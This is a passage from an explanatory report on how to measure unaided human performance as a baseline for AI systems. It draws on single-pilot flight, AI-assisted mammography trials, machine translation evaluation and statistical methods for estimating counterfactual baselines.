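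Rutten and colleagues could give a measured human baseline for one task, noticing when the other pilot falls ill at the controls. A monitoring system that replaced one of the pilots would have to do this at least as well. In a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, it took between 30 seconds and four minutes for anyone to notice, with an average of 1.5 minutes. Pilots in a modern cockpit might be faster or slower, so the 1971 figure is a doubtful standard for such a system.

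Two-pilot flights also do not always have two alert pilots watching each other. Current rules already let one pilot take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, compared with the 120 to 150 minutes expected under the proposal. Many respondents to the project's survey of European pilots said they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. If evaluators compared the proposal with an ideal crew, they would overestimate how much it would reduce safety. But 80% of the crews in the fatigue experiment reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

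EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for single-pilot cruising. The study did not prove that single-pilot cruising is more dangerous. The researchers could not assess how well several systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. But EASA requires proponents to show that safety would not fall, so missing evidence counts against the change.

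EASA currently plans to develop better cockpit technology and use it in two-pilot flights first. It will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety. If it does, the two-pilot baseline will improve. One pilot with the new equipment might then be as safe as two pilots were in 2025, but less safe than two pilots with the same equipment. EASA's requirement of safety equivalent to "today's two-pilot operations" does not specify which of these two-pilot crews a single pilot would have to match.

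## Radiology: reading mammograms before and after AI

Breast screening programmes in Europe normally have two specialists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Health services that are short of radiologists want to know whether AI can replace one of the two. The choice is similar to the one about flying with a single pilot, but screening programmes have two advantages over airlines. Many radiologists still read some mammograms without AI, and later medical records usually show which women had cancer.

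European guidelines call for double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads it. If the two readers in a double-reading programme agree that something looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so programmes track the recall rate as well as the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

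### Cancers that appear between screenings

The detection rate leaves out the cancers that readers miss. Some of these are diagnosed before the next screening, as interval cancers. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in women who attend screening, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

Interval cancers are a better test of a reader than agreement with other readers, because readers can all agree and be wrong. If both readers miss a tumour that an AI system flags, researchers who treat the readers' verdict as the truth will count the AI's correct answer as a false alarm. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed error rates from six studies, two of which counted only cancers found at screening. Agreement is even weaker evidence once everyone uses the same software,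 because readers who follow its marks will agree more often whether or not the marks are right.

Some interval cancers occur even when the reader made no mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. Some tumours grow so fast that they develop entirely after the screening. In a randomised trial, these unavoidable cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so they make a difference between the groups harder to detect without favouring either one.

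### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Long before current AI, radiologists had computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked possible cancers. The radiologist then decided whether each mark deserved follow-up. The FDA approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, but few radiologists used it until Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, they used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

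Early studies mostly tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) software could mark known cancers on selected images. In practice, radiologists had to dismiss almost all of its marks. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, calculated that CAD would at best reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

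They then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the readers caught, was 85.3% with CAD (95% confidence interval 83.6% to 86.9%) and 87.3% without it (84.5% to 89.7%). The readers detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD.

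Better radiologists might have been less likely to use CAD, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at the 107 who read mammograms both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, and their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Automation bias could explain this. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to act on some visible tumours if CAD had not marked them.

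However, Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result. Radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. The comparison also didn't adjust for the year of the mammogram, though it did adjust for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram. If many of the 107 radiologists started without CAD and adopted it later, other changes over those years could have contributed to the result.

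Seventeen years after CAD's approval, mammogram readings with and without it could still be compared because the software had spread unevenly. In the study period, 82 radiologists never used it and 82 always did, while some of the other 107 worked at both sites that had it and sites that didn't. The comparison also depended on five regional registries having recorded whether the radiologist used CAD for each mammogram, which the VA failed to do with its colonoscopy devices. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the registries were digital images read with CAD, so a study of later years would have had far fewer unaided readings.

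The figures also allow a crude check for deskilling. The median radiologist among the 107 used CAD for 93% of mammograms, yet the group's unaided sensitivity was 89.6%, no lower than the 87.3% for all unaided readings. About two thirds of all unaided readings came from radiologists who never used CAD. This is mildly reassuring, but some of the 107 may have done their unaided readings before they adopted CAD, and those readings could not show any loss it caused.

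### MASAI in Sweden

Current AI has done better than CAD did. In the MASAI trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group.

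*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI cut the reading work by 44%. The final results, including interval cancers, are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in *The Lancet*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
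|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial used a non-inferiority test that allowed up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI passed because the upper limit was just below the 1.20 margin. By a rough calculation, two fewer interval cancers in the control group, out of about 93, would have raised the upper limit to the margin. The gain in sensitivity is clearer (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms.

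It therefore matters whether the control radiologists also worked with AI. The trial assigned women, not radiologists, to groups, so a radiologist could read one mammogram with AI and the next without it. If so, the control group measures how well radiologists who also use AI read without it, and any decline in their unaided reading caused by using AI would make AI look better by comparison. Even a slight decline could mean that AI would have failed the non-inferiority test against radiologists who had never used it.

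The gain in detection is much harder to attribute to carryover, because the control radiologists would have had to lose about a fifth of their normal detection rate to produce it. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by a similar proportion, but the Swedish radiologists read in pairs, so one could catch what the other missed. As in the colonoscopy trials, a decline in the control group's detection rate during the trial would suggest carryover.

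### PRAIM in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women who attended screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists in this study, called PRAIM, chose when to use AI software from the company Vara. The software tagged mammograms it rated clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", which displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area if a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious. A mammogram counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software.

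The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, but the control group contained more of the suspicious cases. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They switched because the usual program could enlarge all four images at once and its notes were easier to share with colleagues who did not use the AI software.

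Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of cases that a given set of readers was about equally likely to read with or without AI. The adjusted rates were 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% with an interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The adjusted recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 against 38.3 per 1,000), although the raw rate was higher (44.5 against 38.4).

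The correction more than doubled the apparent gain in detection, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on it. To check for bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a dummy intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of several per cent could remain.

Of the 119 radiologists, 110 read mammograms in the AI group and 117 in the control group, so at least 108 read in both. Working with AI could have weakened their unaided reading, which would inflate the measured benefit of AI. It is also possible that the study understated the benefit, because radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tags in their list of cases before choosing a program. Someone who opened an untagged mammogram in the usual program already knew that the AI had not cleared it, and may have looked harder.

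PRAIM also lacked results for interval cancers, which require two to three years of follow-up. These results matter because AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that do not always become dangerous. The older CAD software also found more of these early cancers without improving sensitivity. If AI is finding cancers that would have caused harm, interval cancers should become rarer.

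The awkward software helped evaluators by giving radiologists a reason to keep reading some mammograms without AI, which preserved some overlap between the groups. During the study, Vara added the ability to enlarge all four images at once. As the software improves in such ways, radiologists will have less reason to switch back to reading without AI.

### EDITH in the United Kingdom

The UK is starting a larger randomised trial called EDITH. Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, in November 2026, and nearly 700,000 women are due to take part, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, describes three arms:

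| Arm | How staff read the mammograms |
|---|---|
| Control | Two human readers, without AI |
| AI as second reader | One human reads first, then the AI looks for missed cancers |
| AI for triage | The AI rates the mammogram first, then one human reads it if the risk is low and two if it is high |

Each site runs all three arms and randomly assigns one to each clinic day. The control readers will therefore usually be people who also work with AI, as in PRAIM. They should still get plenty of unaided practice, because they read before the AI does in every arm except triage, which shows them the AI's rating first. This practice should limit carryover, though readers who know that AI will check their work may take less care.

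EDITH will first report detection and recall. The aim is to find at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, with at most two extra recalls per 1,000. It will report interval cancers only in the final analysis, after women have attended a second screening or completed three years of follow-up. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so complete results are unlikely before the end of 2031, and hospitals could adopt newer AI systems several times before then.

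### What happens when the AI is wrong

Seeing an AI's assessment first can also bias radiologists towards its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

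| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment does not measure lost skill, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, and the effect might disappear once the suggestions were removed. The AI was also wrong much more often than a system in clinical use should be. Still, the most experienced radiologists had learned their work largely without AI. Radiologists who spend as many years reading with AI may not become as good at rejecting its errors.

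An AI's opinion still influences radiologists who see it only after giving their own. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. But this order gives evaluators a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's opinion.

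### What the second reader measured

Double reading exists to catch cancers that one person would miss. It also measures both readers continuously, at no extra cost. Suppose that two readers work independently, that each flags 80 cancers over a few years, and that 64 of these are the same. The first reader caught 64 of the second reader's 80, which suggests a sensitivity of about 80%. If their misses are unrelated, the total number of cancers is about:

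80 × 80 / 64 = 100

Together they flagged 96 different cancers, so both missed about four. But a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, so the readers will miss more of the same cancers than this method assumes, and the 80% estimate will be too high. The figure is still useful for spotting change. If the share of the second reader's cancers that the first reader also flagged fell from 80% to 65%, a manager could investigate without waiting years for interval cancers to appear.

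When AI replaces the second reader, the manager can still calculate how many of the cancers the AI detected the human also caught, as long as the human reads first. But the AI changes over time, as Vara's models did three times during PRAIM. If an update makes the AI better at finding faint tumours, the human reader's score will fall even though the human reads as well as before. The manager would have to run the old and new versions on the same mammograms to tell a weaker reader from a better AI.

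With triage, most mammograms have no second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the software version used in MASAI to Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one person would have read the mammograms of the remaining cancers. If that person misses a cancer, the programme will find out only when the cancer causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. The reader also knows the AI's score, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

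MASAI shows that a programme can give up many second readings and still find more cancers. But it loses a routine way to notice if its radiologists get worse, just as they start to rely on AI.

### PERFORMS: a stored record of human readers

British programmes have another way to check their readers. *Look how far we have come* explains that judging readers on their everyday results can take years because cancers are so rare. A reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year, eight per 1,000 of them with cancer, will see only 40 cancers in that year. If the reader catches 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12 percentage points either way, which could easily hide a serious decline.

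All UK breast screening readers have to take part in PERFORMS, a testing scheme described by Chen, James and colleagues (2023) in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*. Twice a year, it offers a set of 60 cases that usually includes more difficult cancers than readers would meet in ordinary work. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system read ten of these sets, 600 cases in all, that British staff had read between 2012 and 2023. Lunit, a company that makes such AI, funded the study but had no part in producing it. Because the human results already existed, the researchers did not need to find anyone willing to work without AI.

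The same stored results could serve as the human baseline for an AI system built in 2030, however much readers' skills change by then. But they come from a test, and readers who expect several cancers in 60 cases may search differently from those who expect fewer than one in 100. To examine this, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, matched 533 readers' test results with three years of their everyday work. An earlier regional study had found a strong correlation for cancer detection, and Chen, James and colleagues say recent work shows that PERFORMS accurately reflects everyday reading. The cases differ from set to set, so a lower average score in a later year may only mean that the set was harder.

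Old screening records can serve the same purpose. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from the NHS, the British health service. The women were screened in 2015–16, according to Imperial College London, so their doctors' decisions were already on record. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 current sites, without letting it affect care. The mammograms there differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI.

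The NHS study's 43.7% sensitivity for a single reader isn't directly comparable with the 87.3% that Lehman and colleagues reported for American radiologists without CAD, because the American study followed women for at most a year and the NHS study for 39 months. British women attend every three years, so 39 months is long enough to include many cancers found at the next screening, some of which nobody could have seen at the first. Anyone who reuses a human baseline has to apply the same follow-up period to the AI system, or the comparison will mostly measure the difference in follow-up.

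### Have radiologists lost skill?

None of these studies shows that AI has caused lasting deskilling among radiologists, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) found no direct evidence of it either. MASAI and PRAIM compared reading with and without AI over the same period, so they could not show whether unaided reading had worsened since AI arrived.

These studies were not designed to detect a loss of skill, so the absence of proof is not strong evidence that radiologists have kept their skills. England is well placed to look for a loss because a national database holds each reader's screening results from before EDITH, and PERFORMS holds their test scores. The trial will also record how readers behave and perform. If researchers link these records, they can compare each reader's unaided work during the trial with their work before it. Readers at sites outside EDITH could show what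 would have changed anyway, for as long as those sites go without AI.

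## Translation: when the human reference is partly machine-made

No later event shows whether a translation was good, in the way that medical records eventually show which women had cancer. A text can have many good translations, and even experts disagree about which is best. Evaluators of machine translation therefore pay professional translators to translate the test texts too. Their translation, called the human reference, is the field's human baseline.

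A reference translation measures unaided human performance only if the translator worked without machine help. Many translators now do post-editing, in which they correct a machine's output instead of starting from the source text. An evaluator who unknowingly buys a post-edited reference will compare an AI system with a person who used machine translation.

Evaluators use references in two ways. Automatic metrics such as BLEU score a system by how many words and short phrases its output shares with the reference. This takes little effort, but it penalises good translations that use other words. Human raters can also judge the reference alongside the systems' output without knowing which is which, either by ranking the versions or by marking errors and scoring each one. The reference can then rank or score below a system. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation,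 which has compared systems in this way since 2006.

### The parity claim of 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had reached human parity, meaning that raters' scores for its translations and for those of professional translators did not differ significantly. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

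Two other teams re-examined the translations that Microsoft had published. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. Some errors, such as translating the same name in two different ways, are invisible in a single sentence.

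*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and so easier for a machine to translate. The human translators did better than the system on text originally written in Chinese. The paper also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translation. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) similarly found that crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that diverge from the reference and to favour literal machine output.

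Microsoft's system was therefore level with human translators or behind them, depending on who judged it, how much text they saw and where that text came from. WMT has since dealt with two of these problems. In its 2025 evaluation, all the texts were originally in the source language and raters saw each passage in context (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The raters' expertise still varied from one language to another.

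### A Czech reference that began as machine output

In 2020, WMT told the agencies that produced its references not to use machine translation, but one of them did. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, showed that most of the official Czech reference was corrected output from Online-B, an anonymised online translation service that was also one of the systems under test. The agency admitted it after their investigation.

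To see why this matters for automatic scores, suppose two systems translate a French sentence about a delayed train. The metric is the share of a system's words that also appear in the reference, with each reference word matched at most once.

- System A: "Because of snow, the train had two hours of delay."
- System B: "The train was two hours late because of the snow."

A translator who starts from the French might write "Snow meant the train was two hours late," while one who corrects System A's clumsy sentence might write "Because of snow, the train had a delay of two hours." Both references are acceptable, and each system's sentence has ten words.

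| Reference | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from scratch | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Post-edited from System A | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

System B is the more natural translation, and it scores higher against the first reference. System A gets a perfect score against the second reference because the post-editor kept all its words.

The same reversal happened in Czech. Kloudová and colleagues hired two more translators to produce independent references and compared Online-B with a system from Charles University, their own institution.

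| Standard | Online-B | Charles University |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, official post-edited reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| BLEU, first independent reference | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| BLEU, second independent reference | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| WMT raters' score out of 100 | 70.5 | 82.8 |

Anyone who relied on BLEU and the official reference would have chosen the system that raters considered much worse.

This problem did not affect WMT's own ranking, because its raters compared each translation with the English source and not with the reference. They scored the reference blind, as another competitor, and it came first with 85.6, so the winning "human" translation was machine output corrected by a person. In a separate test with 18 raters, the corrections raised Online-B's overall quality from 5.62 to 8.17 out of 10. Nobody rated the two independent translations, so the results do not show whether the post-editor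 did better or worse than someone working unaided.

### How to recognise post-editing

Kloudová and colleagues became suspicious because Online-B matched the reference better than the Charles University system did, although raters had judged Online-B much worse. When they checked each document, they found that the reference was closer to Online-B in 104 of the 130. The Charles University system was a useful comparison because, as far as they knew, it was not online when the agency produced the reference.

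They also found errors that a person starting from the English would probably not have made. Online-B had misspelled the company name Endeavor as "Endeavour", and the reference repeated the mistake. Where the source mentioned a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a celebrity's mansion, the machine's wording misled the post-editor into translating Taco Tuesday as the name of a restaurant.

This method works only if the investigator has the output of the system that the translator used. It also misses heavy editing. In the three documents where the reference was least like Online-B, the researchers found no trace of post-editing, but the translator may have discarded poor machine output and started again. Similarity to machine output doesn't prove post-editing either. One of the independent references, which the researchers believed to be unaided, shared more wording with Online-B than with the post-edited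 reference. A literal translator may arrive at the same phrases as the machine.

In *Post-editese* (2019), Antonio Toral looked for more general traces of post-editing by comparing post-edited translations with translations from scratch in three datasets covering five translation directions. The post-edited texts used simpler, more standardised language and stayed closer to the patterns of the source language. These differences can reveal post-editing in a large collection, but they are poor evidence that a particular translator post-edited a particular text. The machine translation systems involved are also at least seven years old, and today's more fluent models may leave different traces.

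### Fewer reasons to translate from scratch

Post-editing usually pays less per word than translating from scratch. A translator hired at the full rate therefore has a reason to start from machine output without saying so. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies similarly used AI after agreeing not to. Translators who openly accept post-editing work get less practice at translating unaided.

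In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. These figures suggest strong pressure on the profession, but an evaluator judging whether translators can still supply a human baseline would also need to know how much of their remaining work they do from scratch and when they last translated a text that way.

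Old reference translations are a weaker substitute than the stored PERFORMS results in radiology, because published translations may be in a language model's training data, and a model trained on them will look better than it is. WMT tries to avoid this by collecting recent texts for every contest. But somebody then has to translate the new texts, and translators always have machine output at hand.

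### When the human reference stops winning

Human references no longer rank first as reliably as they once did. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at WMT evaluations in which raters marked and weighted each error. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. It did better in WMT's main results for 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, placed it in the top group in seven of 11 pairs. This is an easier test than ranking first, because a top group can contain several translations that the raters' scores cannot separate.

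In 2025, the human reference made the top group in only six of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 of 16. The results varied greatly between languages, as these scores out of 100 show:

| Languages | Human reference | Best system | Rank of human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
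| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |

Part of this variation may come from the raters. Professional translators, in two cases alongside linguists, rated six of the 15 pairs, and the human reference made the top group in five of them. Researchers, students and paid crowd workers with good language skills rated most of the other nine pairs, and the reference made the top group in only one of those nine. If the type of rater made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 90. This fits what Toral and colleagues found in 2018. But the languages and translation agencies also differed, and machine translation may be weaker in Icelandic and Estonian, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

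The way raters score translations could also put human translations at a disadvantage. An MT researcher with experience in human translation re-examined 40 Serbian documents, marking exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as errors. The idiomatic passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human reference and about 3.5% in Gemini's translation. When errors and idiomatic passages were combined into one score, Gemini ranked first and the human reference third among the nine translations. The official results had ranked the human reference sixth, but part of the difference may be because the researcher marked the errors afresh.

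### What "human" meant

WMT's human translators are professionals, but they do not all work to the same standard. Different sponsors paid for different language pairs in 2025, so several agencies took part. Kocmi and colleagues note that the references do not necessarily get as much checking as a published book or a sworn legal translation. A system that beats these references is better than ordinary agency work, which may be the right comparison for a company that buys such work, but not for a literary publisher.

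Two professional translations of the same texts can also rank differently. WMT's two human references for English to German came first and third of 16 in 2022, and its two in 2024 came sixth and ninth of 19. In the evaluations Kim and colleagues examined, the share of a reference's passages in which raters marked at least one error ranged from 19% to 87%. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) tested references from four kinds of translators, from general agencies to translation scholars. Agreement between automatic metrics and raters depended partly on who had produced the reference.

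The human score is hardly usable as a baseline for translation from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The human reference scored 9.6 out of 100 and Gemini scored 9.8, and the four raters barely agreed. Either the translations were nearly useless or something went wrong with the rating. Either way, Gemini's slightly higher score doesn't show that it translates into Maasai as well as a competent person.

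It is also hard to know how much of the human work in these contests was unaided. A rule against machine translation failed to prevent post-editing in 2020, when the available systems were much worse. Online-B's output needed so much correction that it left obvious traces. A translator who started from the output of a good 2025 system could have changed far less, which would make the result harder to tell from unaided work.

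### Two kinds of human in 2026

WMT (2026) then changed the policy, encouraging translators to post-edit machine output and warning that many language pairs would have no human reference. Some pairs still had a translation from scratch, and the results listed the two kinds of human work separately. Evaluators could now tell whether a "human" translation was aided or unaided, provided the translators had followed their instructions.

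*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the rankings from WMT's published ratings. Human translation from scratch came first among the 44 entries compared. Post-editing came eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. The two ranks differ because a spoken document counted as a single passage, while a software document could contain up to 37. The ranks are rough, since raters did not judge every entry on the same passages and human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs. Still, they don't support the idea that unaided translators have become irrelevant as a standard.

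An AI judge produced almost the opposite result. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that scores translations without a reference. The model gave post-editing an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. In the two language pairs that had both, it ranked the post-edited version first and the unaided translation fifteenth. Its developers suggested that it might reward polish, or might tolerate text that follows the source closely and penalise the freer choices of unaided translators. The human ratings make the second explanation more likely. An organisation that used such a judge to compare its translators with AI could conclude that unaided people were mediocre when human raters would have put them first.

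For ten language pairs, WMT had no human reference of either kind. Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes by having seven AI models translate each document and using automatic metrics to choose the best version. In their first attempt, the chosen translation was in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh, because the metrics measured fluency but not whether the language was correct. They fixed this before submitting the final set.

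The machine-made substitutes ranked systems well. The researchers tested them on passages that also had a human translation from scratch, and measured agreement with the raters' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for unrelated rankings. Tau was 0.83 for rankings based on the substitutes and 0.82 for those based on the human reference. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the substitutes, scored highest against them, while human raters put it eighth. This resembles the Czech case, where a system also gained an advantage from its own words.

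Machine-made references may be good enough for comparing a new system with a previous one, as long as the evaluator discounts the results of any system that helped write them. They cannot replace the human baseline, because a high score against them only means that a system's output resembles other machines' output.

### Have translators lost skill?

The fall in the human reference's rank between 2022 and 2025 does not show that translators have become worse. Systems improved greatly, which would push people down the ranking even if they translated as well as ever. WMT also changed its languages, raters and agencies, and in 2025 it deliberately chose harder texts. Kim and colleagues point out that even the raters' absolute scores are not comparable from year to year.

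A direct test would be to have translators who now mostly post-edit translate new texts under supervision, without AI. Raters could then judge this work blind, mixed with translations of similar texts that the same translators produced before they began post-editing. Agencies often keep these older translations. Using the same raters for both sets would prevent changing standards from affecting the comparison. The test should also record time, because a translator who is out of practice might produce equally good work more slowly.

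That would measure how much the translators' unaided work had changed. Comparing them with similar translators who had kept working from scratch could show how much of the change post-editing had caused. Newcomers who have only ever corrected machine output would need a separate comparison.

Carryover could also affect style. After years of post-editing, translators might start to write like the machine even when they work without it. Toral's measures could detect this if researchers applied them to the same translators' unaided work over time. The WMT evaluations, Toral's 2019 study and the study by Kloudová and colleagues compared translations with one another and did not follow individual translators, so they cannot show whether anyone's unaided work has deteriorated.

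## Estimating the missing comparison from existing data

Testing translators under supervision, without AI, takes time and money, so an organisation may first want to know how much it can learn from records it already has. Hospitals, courts and software firms keep years of logs of who handled each case, when, and often what happened next. Statisticians can use these logs in several ways to estimate how people would have done without a system. Each method replaces the missing human results with results from another time or place, such as an earlier year, another hospital or an afternoon when the system was down. These methods depend on the substitute being a fair comparison, which tends to be a less safe assumption after years of AI use.

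### Records from before the system

A historical control is a set of cases from before the system arrived. It measures the pre-AI baseline directly, and later skill loss can't affect results already on file. It is harder to use those results to judge how people would do without the system now. The FDA warned about changes in patients and practice, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that hospitals also change how they measure and record findings. If a clinic starts recording tiny growths that it used to ignore, its detection rate will rise even though its doctors spot no more growths than before.

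The mix of work can change too, as in METR's example of the engineer. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that an employer with time records from before and after AI arrived can work out how much people switched between tasks and so narrow down the estimate of the gain, which it couldn't do with current records alone.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the system arrived and projects their trend forward. Suppose that a clinic's detection rate rose by half a point a year, from 26% in 2017 to 28% in 2021, when the clinic installed the software. In 2026, the rate with the software is 31%. If the earlier trend had continued, doctors without the software would have reached 30.5%, so the software accounts for only half a point of the 3-point rise since 2021.

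The projected 30.5% is an estimate of the maintained-skill baseline, and it gets less reliable every year. If the true trend were 0.3 points a year, the projection would fall to 29.5% and the software's gain would triple to 1.5 points. Even with 3,000 examinations a year, five annual figures would not be enough to distinguish this trend from the one used in the projection.

This method works best for sudden effects, such as a jump in the month of installation. Skill may fade over many months, and a slow decline is hard to distinguish from other gradual changes. And if the software is always on, all the results after installation are aided, so the evaluator will see a loss of skill only if it makes the aided work worse.

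### Borrowing a comparison from elsewhere

Difference-in-differences replaces the projected trend with the change observed in places that did not adopt the system. The 4.9-point gain at the VA is an estimate of this kind. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received a device. That is plausible at the VA, which chose the facilities at random. Most hospitals decide for themselves whether to adopt AI, and one that buys it may also buy better endoscopes in the same year, which could violate the assumption.

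If only one hospital adopts a system, there may be no single hospital similar enough to compare it with. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several non-adopters' results, with weights chosen so that the average matches the adopter's results before adoption as closely as possible. The evaluator then assumes that the average would have kept matching the adopter's results if the hospital had not adopted the system.

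Both methods estimate the maintained-skill baseline if staff at the comparison sites kept working without AI, which becomes less likely over time. Doctors who trained with AI take jobs at hospitals that lack it, and if they never learned to work unaided, the comparison group gets weaker and the AI system looks better than it is. Staff at those hospitals may also consult a chatbot on their phones, which makes the system look worse than it is if the chatbot helps them.

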